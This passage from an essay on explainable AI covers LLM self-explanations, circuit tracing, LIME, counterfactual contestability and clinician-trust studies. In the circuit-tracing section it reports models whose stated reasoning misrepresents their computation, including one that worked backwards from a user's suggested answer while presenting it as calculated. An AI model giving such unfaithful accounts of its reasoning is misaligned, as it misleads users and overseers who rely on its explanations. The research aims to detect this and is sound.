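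Even without introspection, an explanation can help a reader to predict what the model will do in other cases. This resembles the earlier definition of an informative explanation, which has to narrow down what the model could be. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, who differs in at most two features. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

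$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is about 33%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations also help human participants predict what a model will do.

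Mayne and colleagues compared these explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. They found that a model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger, and take this as evidence of self-knowledge. They may be right, but a model's decisions and explanations could also follow the same general habits without the model having inspected how it reached its first answer. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the model will treat similar patients, but it matters more to someone who wants to contest one decision.

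Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: after reading them, all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A doctor can use a model's self-explanation as a clue to how it treats similar patients, but should check by asking the model about one of them.

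### Tracing the internal computation

Attribution graphs don't rely on what the model writes about itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make one.

A language model does most of its computation in two kinds of component. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a test result to the place where the model is writing its advice. *Multi-layer perceptrons* (MLPs) process the information at each position. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things.

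The first step is therefore to train a more readable replacement for the MLPs. It has many more units than the original, but only a few are active at once, so each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a symptom. (Researchers call these units "features" too, but they are inside the model, whereas marker A and disease type are inputs.) Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \text{a penalty for active units},$$

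where $y^\ell$ is the output of the original MLP in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the replacement's imitation of it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, the largest replacement had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active at each position on average.

The imitation is imperfect, so the next step adapts it to one *prompt*, the text that the model is responding to. Researchers add error terms that make up the difference from the original, and fix the attention at the values it had for this prompt. The adapted version then gives exactly the same output as the original. The direct influence of unit $s$ on a later unit $t$ is now just a product,

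$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. All the influences on a unit add up to its total input. The active units and the influences between them form the graph. It can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the less important ones, typically cutting the number of units by a factor of ten while explaining about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar units by hand.

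The graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original, so the last step is to test the graph by suppressing or activating groups of units in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for a question about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. When asked which other symptom to check for, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "visual disturbances". The graph linked her pregnancy and blood pressure to units for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt didn't name, and linked those units to other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia units, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits another diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model used the preeclampsia diagnosis, and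 a written explanation alone could not have provided that evidence.

A graph can also show that a self-explanation is wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of units to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In another example, a user suggested the final answer to a problem that required a cosine the model could not compute. The graph showed that the model found a value for the cosine by working backwards from the suggested answer, although its reasoning presented the value as the result of a calculation.

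### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs contain unexplained error terms and omit inactive units, even when their inactivity is what matters.

The graph's largest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It shows what information the model moved from one position to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered B because a unit marked B as the correct option, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

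The same gap could leave the most important step out of Ana's graph. Suppose a language model had learned the drug model's rules and used attention to look up the relevant marker. The graph would lead from a high marker A to the recommendation, without showing that the model looked up marker A because Ana has type I disease. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a way to explain attention in terms of the same units and add that explanation to the graphs.

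### From one prompt to the whole model

A graph for one prompt does not describe the whole model, much as an explanation of Ana's case does not describe the whole drug model. The graph fixes the attention and error terms at their values for that prompt, and a different prompt can activate different units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no unit that was active for all twelve. A researcher who had studied only one of the prompts would have an incomplete list of the units that can produce even this simple output.

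The replacement does have some connections that are the same for every prompt, which researchers call *global weights*. These might seem to provide the missing description of the whole model, but many are strong connections between units that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the weight $V_{st}$ between two units according to how often and how strongly they are active together:

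$$V_{st} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

Adjusting the weights makes many more of the strongest connections understandable, but it brings back the problem that averages can hide important effects. The adjusted weight between two units that are never active together is zero, so a unit that always silences another has an adjusted weight of zero, however important it is.

The approach worked well for a narrow task, two-digit addition. When the researchers considered only units active in that task, most connections made sense and showed a general version of the addition method that the graph for 36 + 59 had revealed. Outside such tasks, the researchers found the global connections mostly hard to understand, partly because the weights leave out influences that pass through attention. Kamath and colleagues' work helps with the attention problem, but it adds explanations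 to graphs that each still describe one prompt.

Anthropic has released software that lets other researchers draw attribution graphs. A hospital could use them to investigate a worrying answer from a model whose internals it can access. A patient who uses a commercial assistant can't make one, and a graph of somebody else's question may not apply to theirs.

### Checking the advice itself

A user can check a model's written reasons as an argument, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) propose checking them in stages, separating what the user asked for, what the model assumed, which products it considered and how it chose. Suppose a parent asks for an SUV or minivan that seats six and costs at most $20,000. If the reasons mention five seats, or cover only SUVs, the parent can see the mistake.

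Checking the facts takes more work. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations from seven models against the users' explicit requirements for the transmission or driven wheels. They confirmed 34 violations and found evidence that 356 recommendations met the requirements. They couldn't resolve most of the rest, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car.

Users can also run a small version of the hint test. Someone who suspects that an assistant recommends expensive flights because it has read their bank emails can repeat the request without giving it access to those emails. They would need to do this several times, because answers vary by chance. This could reveal a difference of hundreds of dollars in fares, but detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points in loan approvals would take thousands of applications, which is feasible for an auditor but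 not for a borrower.

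## What would an adequate account of one decision contain?

A language model writes its reasons in ordinary words, so they are at least easy to read. Many other models work on pixels, numerical codes or logarithms, so somebody has to choose the units for explaining their outputs. That choice can determine whether a fact about a person seems to count for a decision, against it or not at all.

### How the choice of units changes an explanation

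LIME's interpretable representation is a list of ones and zeros showing which words of a text or patches of a picture are present. The model can't take this list as input, so LIME has to convert each altered list back into a text or a picture.

According to *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024), this return step causes most of the problems. One can switch off a word by deleting it, but image models need a value for every pixel, so LIME switches off a patch by painting over it with its average colour. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a model had classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 84%. They divided it into 11 patches and painted over all but one. With average colours, the probability was still 78%. With a random colour for each patch it was 56%, and with black it was 15%. Somebody who saw only the average-colour result would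 conclude that the ten hidden patches hardly mattered.

The same thing happened across a large set of photographs. Average colours hid less than any other colouring, especially when the patches were small, while the other colourings differed little from one another. Sokol and Flach use this to question a well-known demonstration that used LIME to show that a classifier distinguished wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. The average colour of a patch of snow is nearly white, so painting over the patch with it removes very little. However, this would make LIME understate the influence of snow, so it is a poor reason to doubt that snow mattered.

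Tables of numbers are harder still. Switching off "70 grams of sugar" could mean changing it to any other amount, so LIME usually divides each feature into bands. If $x$ is the case to explain and $z$ is an altered copy, then

$$z'_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_i \text{ is in the same band as } x_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% to patients with a blood value below 40, 20% to those between 40 and 80, and 30% to those above 80, and a third of patients are in each group. One patient has a value of 70. If all copies have equal weight, LIME's coefficient is the average risk inside the patient's band minus the average risk outside it.

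| Bands | Risk inside the patient's band | Risk outside it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40, 40 to 80, above 80 | 20% | 20% | none |
| Below 40, above 40 | 25% | 10% | +15 points |
| Below 80, above 80 | 15% | 30% | −15 points |

All three results are correct, but they compare the patient with different people. The effect also depends on the mix of copies. With three bands, if three quarters of the copies outside the patient's band have low values, the risk outside falls to 15% and the effect becomes +5 points. Anyone who controls the sample can therefore influence the explanation, and Sokol and Flach show how to do this without changing the bands.

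They recommend letting a decision tree choose the bands, so that cases in the same band get similar outputs. On four datasets, these bands matched the outcomes about as well as LIME's usual quarters of the data, with far fewer groups. In the example, a tree would put the cut-offs at 40 and 80, but LIME would still show no effect because it merges the low and high bands into one "outside" group. The tree is a better explanation here because it shows all three risks.

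### Readable features and concepts

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report from experience with real applications that people can find even a model as simple as a regression impossible to understand if its features are obscure. They argue that converting features into a readable form is as essential as preparing them for the model.

*Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) compares explanation methods using a model of fishing vessels. One of the model's nine features is the logarithm of how far a vessel's distance from its starting point deviates from a straight trend. This feature is useful to the model, but a coastguard officer would rather read that the vessel was zigzagging.

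Some behaviour can't be expressed in the chosen units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No list of patches can explain this, because the sepia tone is a property of the whole picture.

In *concept-based models*, the readable units are part of the model itself. One part estimates concepts that people have named, and a second part uses only those estimates to produce the output. A model of X-rays might first estimate whether a joint has narrowed and whether there is a bone spur, then grade the arthritis from these two estimates. A doctor who sees that the first part has missed a spur can correct that estimate and get a new grade. Developers need training cases labelled with the concepts, and the list of concepts must include whatever matters for the task.

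The names can also mislead, because an estimate may carry more information than its name suggests. This problem is called *concept leakage*. For example, a version of the drug model might read blood samples and pass only an estimate for each marker to its second part. Training could lead it to give a high marker A the value 0.9 in type I disease and 0.8 in type II. The second part could then use the decimals to distinguish the disease types, and an explanation that mentioned only "high marker A" would omit the disease type. Rounding each estimate to yes or no would prevent this particular leak, but might make the model less accurate.

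### Finding a rule for one person

An explanation also depends on who the person is compared with. Some methods make this comparison group explicit by searching past cases for a group that includes the person and a simple rule that works well for that group. The rule itself makes the prediction, so it can't misrepresent a separate black-box model.

He, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Interpretable Classification*, look for one if-then rule per person. Each candidate consists of facts that are true of the person, together with a predicted outcome. Its *precision* is the share of matching past cases that had this outcome, and its *recall* is the share of past cases with this outcome that match the rule. The score is

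$$\alpha \times \text{precision} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{recall},$$

where the user chooses $\alpha$. The algorithm tries every rule with one condition, then every rule with two, and stops when the longer rules score no better than the shorter ones. This avoids checking all $2^M$ combinations of $M$ features, but it may miss a better rule that is longer still.

Suppose the past cases are the eight kinds of patient in the drug model, with its recommendation as the outcome. Four of the eight get the drug. "Marker A is high" matches four kinds, three of which get the drug, so precision and recall are both 0.75 and the score is 0.75 whatever $\alpha$ is. Adding "type I disease" raises precision to 1 and lowers recall to 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the longer rule also scores 0.75, so the algorithm keeps a shorter one, which could equally be "marker B is high" because it has the same score. With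 $\alpha = 0.9$ the longer rule scores 0.95 and beats the shorter ones, but "both markers are high" also scores 0.95.

He and colleagues tested two settings of $\alpha$ on 16 datasets. With the better setting for each dataset, their method's accuracy was higher than a random forest's, or within about two percentage points of it, on 13 of them. On a dataset about cars, it was 73%, compared with 97% for the random forest. They also tried to predict whether breast cancer would spread, using 1,522 features. Their method was correct for 19 of 30 test patients and the random forest for 17, a difference too small to mean much. The search took almost 18 hours with $\alpha = 0.7$ and produced only two distinct rules for the 30 patients, so the rules were barely personalised.

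A rule can have no exceptions among past cases and still be a weak reason. In the paper's worked example, the new case fits two such rules, which predict opposite outcomes. Two past cases support one rule, and only one supports the other. A person given either rule alone would find it more convincing than they should.

### Learning a reference class

Huang and Juba (2025), in *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution*, search for the group and the rule together. For a person $x^*$, they look for a group $S$ and a rule $c$ that uses only about two features, so as to minimise

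$$\Pr\{c(x) \neq y \mid x \in S\}, \quad \text{where } x^* \in S \text{ and } S = \{x : w \cdot x \ge 0\}.$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome, and each feature is measured from its average. The weights $w$ define a boundary through the centre of the data, and the group is everyone on one side of it. This restriction stops the method from choosing a group that contains only the person.

The algorithm first builds a long list of two-feature rules by going through pairs of features and pairs of past cases. For each rule, it starts with a group whose boundary has the person well inside, finds the cases in the group that the rule gets wrong, and turns the boundary to exclude more of them. If this would also exclude the person, it turns the boundary back until the person is exactly on it. After many such steps, it tests the pairs of rule and group on further cases and uses the pair with the fewest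 errors.

For Ana, an ideal result would be the group "patients with type I disease" and the rule "recommend the drug if marker A is high". This pair has no errors and includes both facts that matter.

The paper proves that if the best possible pair has an error rate of $\text{opt}$, the algorithm will very probably find one with an error rate of at most

$$O(\text{opt}^{1/4}) + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, given enough data. The fourth root makes this a weak promise. If the best pair is wrong about 1% of its group, the bound is about 32% before the unstated constant. It also describes the average over the group, which is no guarantee for the person, who may be on its very edge. And it requires features that are spread out smoothly, which excludes yes/no features like Ana's.

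The method did better on five medical datasets than its guarantee suggests. Compared with the best single two-feature rule for everyone, it reduced the error rate from 23.1% to 15.4% for hepatitis and from 7.9% to 4.7% for breast tumours. It beat the single rule on four datasets and equalled it on the fifth, though only two of the improvements were statistically significant. Logistic regression did at least as well on all five. Huang and Juba prefer their method because people can read a rule with two features. But the formula that defines the group may include a weight for every feature, so telling a patient which group they are in could take a formula as long as the one for logistic regression. A hospital could avoid this by considering only groups that it can name, such as patients with one type of disease.

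### Justification, recourse and contestability

No choice of units or group is best for every purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates three things people want from explanations of automated decisions.

*Justification* concerns whether an institution should be using the model. Most of the evidence concerns the whole population, such as how often the model is right and whether it measures the right thing. A model that predicts health costs, for example, may be a poor guide to who needs care. Experts have to produce this evidence, and the institution has to show that the model is reliable. An explanation of Ana's recommendation can't justify using the model, however good the explanation is.

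Recourse is advice on how to get a better result from the next decision. For example, an employer might tell a rejected applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview. Such advice assumes that the decision was sound and that both sides want the applicant to succeed.

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that the subject of a decision can use as a basis for demanding that the institution change it. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that somebody reviews the case, and doesn't have to prove the decision wrong. The subject and the institution have opposing interests here, and the subject has to find the error.

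Their analysis assumes that the model decides alone. If a doctor or loan officer makes the final decision, the subject also needs to know what that person did with the model's advice, because a professional may decide badly despite a sound prediction or correct a bad one.

### Counterfactuals for recourse and for contesting a decision

Recourse and contestability usually need different counterfactuals. For recourse, a search for counterfactuals should vary what a person can change, such as savings or work experience. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is useless as advice, but it may be what the applicant needs to contest the decision, because it shows that age affected the result when everything else stayed the same. Searches for discrimination therefore vary features such as race, sex and age, which people can't readily change.

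The division has exceptions. A person can change religion, for example, but no lender should suggest it. A feature is relevant to contesting a decision if the institution should not be using it, and most such features happen to be ones that people can't change.

The usual search methods favour recourse because they return the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. If the distance measure treats a year of experience as the smaller change, the explanation will mention only experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, since there is no neutral way to measure which change is smaller. This seems right, and it means a method designed to give good advice can hide discrimination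 without anyone intending it.

A counterfactual may also be only part of what someone needs to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and was rejected after personality tests. He needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, and he had to show that his score reflected his condition and that the condition didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

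### Why there are so many combinations to check

Suspect features need to be checked in combination as well as one at a time, because changing one alone may not alter the decision even when changing two together would. Suppose an applicant would still have been rejected as a white woman, and also as a man of her own race, but would have been accepted as a white man.

The drug model can behave in the same way. A patient with type I disease and two low markers scores 0. Changing only the disease type leaves the score at 0, and so does changing only marker B. Changing both raises it to 2, because marker B now counts and is high. If disease type and marker B were the suspect features, someone who checked each one separately would wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

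With $n$ suspect features that each have two values, a check can either change each feature or leave it alone. This gives $2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2 = 2^n$ combinations. One of them changes nothing and merely repeats the original case, so the number of counterfactuals to check is

$$2^n - 1.$$

Two features need 3 checks, five need 31 and ten need 1,023. Features with more than two values need more.

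Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals take more work than people have assumed. With ten features, a bank can test all 1,023 combinations of changes in moments, but nobody wants to read 1,023 results, and a bank that selects a few can choose ones that don't reflect badly on it. The bank or an auditor could instead test every combination and report only those that reverse the decision. This becomes impractical with 30 features, which have over a billion combinations.

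Even a complete check can miss discrimination. If a model uses a person's district as a stand-in for race, changing the recorded race but not the district may leave the decision unchanged.

### Errors that counterfactuals miss

A model can also be wrong about someone without using any forbidden feature. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Under the counterfactual explanation he receives, his predicted risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. This is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model relied on, and he can object that it doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition. If the counterfactual had been about his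 sleep instead, he might never have discovered the problem.

Mistakes in the data are even harder to find this way. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if she read that the ratio had to be below 40% and knew hers was 30%. But the search may instead find that a larger deposit would have been enough, which is true but gives her no hint of the error. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable.

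An account of a decision should include the facts the institution used, even those that the explanation doesn't mention. It should also include the uncertainty of the prediction. Huang and Grote point out that this uncertainty isn't really an explanation but can still help someone contest a decision. A refusal is a better candidate for review when the predicted risk is barely above the threshold than when it is far above it.

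### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose that subjects should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a different test score, then with a different race. This would make it harder for an institution to select convenient explanations, and would let people use what only they know about themselves.

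There are good reasons for the limit. With enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. Ana could reconstruct the drug model with seven questions, one for each other kind of patient. Real models would take many more, but a company that wants to keep its model secret won't allow unlimited questions. People who understand a model can also adjust their applications to suit it, and well-off people are likely to be best at this.

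A person who can ask only a few questions may not know which to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with a headache, who knows everything about their own daily life but not which parts are relevant. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could help, much as a doctor would. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

The proposal is most useful where a wrong decision does serious harm and the subject has a specific suspicion. It doesn't help when the records are wrong. The subject also has to trust the institution to run the questions on the model that made the decision, though an independent auditor could check this.

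### What the account should contain

An adequate account of one decision should meet six requirements:

- It uses units that the reader can recognise and check, and gives the recorded value of each.
- It states a contrast, such as a different decision or a named group of people, since the reasons depend on it.
- It is faithful to the model that made the decision, and gives the error if it is only an approximation.
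- It states its range of validity, meaning which changes would leave the reasons and the result as they are.
- It gives the uncertainty of the prediction and, for advice, of the benefit.
- It has a use for its reader, who may want to check a record, make a plan, choose a treatment or demand a review.

These requirements can conflict, most obviously brevity and completeness. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow an explanation in which hundreds of features contribute, even if every weight is visible, so LIME's explanations are shorter but somewhat less accurate. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues extracted rules from the model of fishing vessels, a random forest of 100 trees, and 9,515 remained after they removed redundant ones. Any account that a person could read must omit nearly all of them. It helps to give a short account first and more detail on request, but somebody still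 has to decide what the short account includes.

An explanation that is faithful to the model can be hard to accept. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that an explanation can also be faithful to a flawed model and of little use to anybody. They compared four explanations of why their model classifies vessels as moving forward. A straight path counted against this classification according to TreeSHAP, but in favour of it according to Kernel SHAP, LIME and the extracted rules. They considered the majority more plausible because vessels moving forward usually travel in straight lines. But TreeSHAP calculates its values from the model's trees, so it may have picked up something odd that the model really does. Choosing the explanation that agrees with common sense is risky, because readers looking for the model's mistakes need to see where the model departs from common sense.

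Stating the uncertainty and range of validity also takes up space. Recourse and contestability usually need different counterfactuals, so an account with only one counterfactual tends to serve one purpose at the expense of the other.

### An account of Ana's recommendation

Ana's account also needs evidence about the drug. Suppose a randomised trial included 800 patients with type I disease and a high marker A. Of the 400 who took the drug, 80 got worse, compared with 120 of the 400 who didn't. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 16. Suppose also that the hospital has tried the second model described earlier, which is equally accurate but uses marker B in type I disease. Ana's account could then read as follows.

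> We recommend this drug because you have type I disease and your blood test showed a high level of marker A. If marker A had been low, our model would not have recommended it. Your marker B is also high, but this made no difference. It would matter only if you had type II disease, and we would then still recommend the drug. In a trial of 800 people with type I disease and high marker A, 30 in 100 got worse without the drug and 20 in 100 got worse with it. The true difference is probably between 4 and 16 in 100. Nobody can tell in advance whether you are one of the people it would help. Another equally accurate model also recommends the drug for you, but because of marker B, so we are surer of the recommendation than of the reason for it. Our model used only your disease type and these two markers. Please tell us if any of them is wrong, or if you have another condition that might matter.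 You can decline the drug or ask a doctor to review this advice.

The first paragraph draws a contrast with a type I patient whose marker A is low. The account leaves out Shapley values because they could mislead Ana about marker B. It matches the model exactly, which is possible only because the model is so small. For a larger model, the hospital would have to replace "this made no difference" with a statement of how often that is true among similar patients.

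This account takes four paragraphs for a model with only three features, and it still leaves out what the model does for type II patients with a low marker B. A doctor who uses the model for other patients needs to know that, though Ana doesn't.

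## Do explanations make the trust of professionals and subjects better founded?

An account like Ana's should help her and her doctor decide how much to rely on the recommendation. If the model has made a mistake, the account should give them a reason to doubt the recommendation. Researchers have tested explanations on doctors, nurses, people playing the part of loan officers, and members of the public. But many of these experiments measure only how much people trust a system, not whether they trust it in the right cases.

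### How researchers measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. Researchers can also record *reliance*, which is how often people follow the system's advice. Counting right and wrong advice separately is more informative, because it shows whether people *over-rely* by accepting wrong advice or *under-rely* by rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes *appropriate reliance* as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. People would do this if their trust were calibrated, meaning high when the system is right and low when it is wrong.

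Counting right and wrong advice together can hide a lack of calibration. Suppose a system answers yes/no questions and is right in a share $p$ of cases. A doctor follows a share $r$ of its right advice and a share $w$ of its wrong advice. She then decides correctly in a share

$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-w)$$

of cases, and $r - w$ shows how well she tells right advice from wrong. If the system is right 80% of the time and she follows 70% of its advice regardless, 62% of her decisions are correct. Now suppose a persuasive explanation leads her to follow 90% of the advice, again regardless. Her trust has gone up and 74% of her decisions are correct, but $r - w$ is still zero. She has gained only because the system is usually right. For a group of patients about whom it is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would reduce her correct decisions from 46% to 42%.

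In most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided alone, then saw the advice and decided again. This let researchers see who corrected a mistake because of good advice and who gave up a right answer because of bad advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations that people could explore in conversation with an assistant. Participants who trusted the system more corrected more of their mistakes but also gave up more of their right answers, and the two effects cancelled out.

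Few medical studies collect this kind of evidence. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and 23 that measured how well people did the task, but only two that measured reliance.

### What clinicians say and what they do

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) tested three types of explanation on 39 hospital nurses and physicians. The explanations were for a neural network's predictions of whether patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw five artificial patients, each with an attribution, a counterfactual and an anchor. They then rated, from −2 to +2, how far they agreed that each explanation had increased their trust in the predictions and their understanding of the model.

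| Explanation | Increased trust | Increased understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Anchor | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals use attributions as the main type of explanation and also offer the others. The evidence for this is weak, because attributions led by only about a fifth of a point and nobody tested whether participants could predict what the model would do. An attribution can be easy to read and still mislead, as Ana's Shapley value for marker B does.

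All five patients were at high risk, and an expert had checked that they looked that way. Trusting the model was therefore always right, and the study could not show whether an explanation would help a nurse recognise a false alarm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, because it included only cases where the advice was correct. In such an experiment, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will make them more accurate.

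A larger study did include wrong advice. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns", and marks where on the skin it found them. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well.

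The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnoses. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The system scored 81% on the researchers' test images, so the clinicians still rejected a good deal of correct advice.

The paper reports that explanations increased trust by 17.5%, but the average rating rose only from about 6.7 to just under 7, or between 3% and 4%. The larger figure seems to be an average of the percentage changes for individual pictures. That method counts a change from 2 to 4 as a 100% rise, but a change from 4 to 2 as only a 50% fall. Everyone also received the explanations last, so part of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

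The ratings show little sign of calibration. In the final phase, the clinicians could see how confident the system was, yet their average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. If the system is right more often when it is more confident, they should have trusted the low-confidence predictions less. After seeing explanations, they also agreed with the system more often. Agreement rose from 77.1% to 79.5% overall, and from 63% to 67.9% on the pictures the system got wrong. The second increase may be due to chance, but it is not evidence that explanations helped clinicians notice the system's mistakes.

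Whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis mattered far more. Trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't. Experts can reasonably judge a system by their own opinion, but this gives no protection when they are mistaken. Clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely did this had the largest fall in accuracy when explanations were added to the diagnoses, so the clinicians who most needed help may have been the least able to use it.

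*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes another experiment with a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heatmaps that showed which parts of the scan had influenced the model raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not statistically significant.

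Interviews suggest that clinicians want more than explanations before they rely on a model. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists liked seeing the features for and against each prediction, but would use the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview. They also asked for continuing data on how well it performed. A record of good performance is a better reason to trust a model than a convincing explanation of one case. The 16 HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) also described trust as conditional and slow to develop.

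### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Researchers can test whether explanations protect people from wrong recommendations only if some of the recommendations are wrong. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 or 1 (the best choice). The clinicians made some choices alone and others with a recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time.

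They scored 0.357 on average without advice. Correct recommendations raised this to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, and wrong ones lowered it to 0.299, which was a significant decline. The explanations that came with the wrong recommendations made some difference to the scores:

| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
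| Wrong recommendation, empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

The empty explanation stated only that the recommendations used patients' diagnostic codes. It tested whether the mere presence of an explanation had an effect.

The safer conclusion from this study is that the explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that explanations make bad advice more harmful. The score of 0.262 is significantly worse than 0.357, but that difference combines the effect of the wrong recommendation with the effect of its explanation. The effect of the explanation alone is the difference between 0.262 and 0.298, and the study found no significant differences between the types of explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance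 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) has a better design for this question because it separates the two effects by revealing the prediction and its explanation in stages.

The clinicians made worse choices when they had a wrong recommendation supported by four facts about the patient than when they had no advice, but their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 in both cases. Those who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful but followed them much less often. Clinicians who were "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

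*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared wrong advice with and without explanations. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from ordinary models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays as explanations.

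| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

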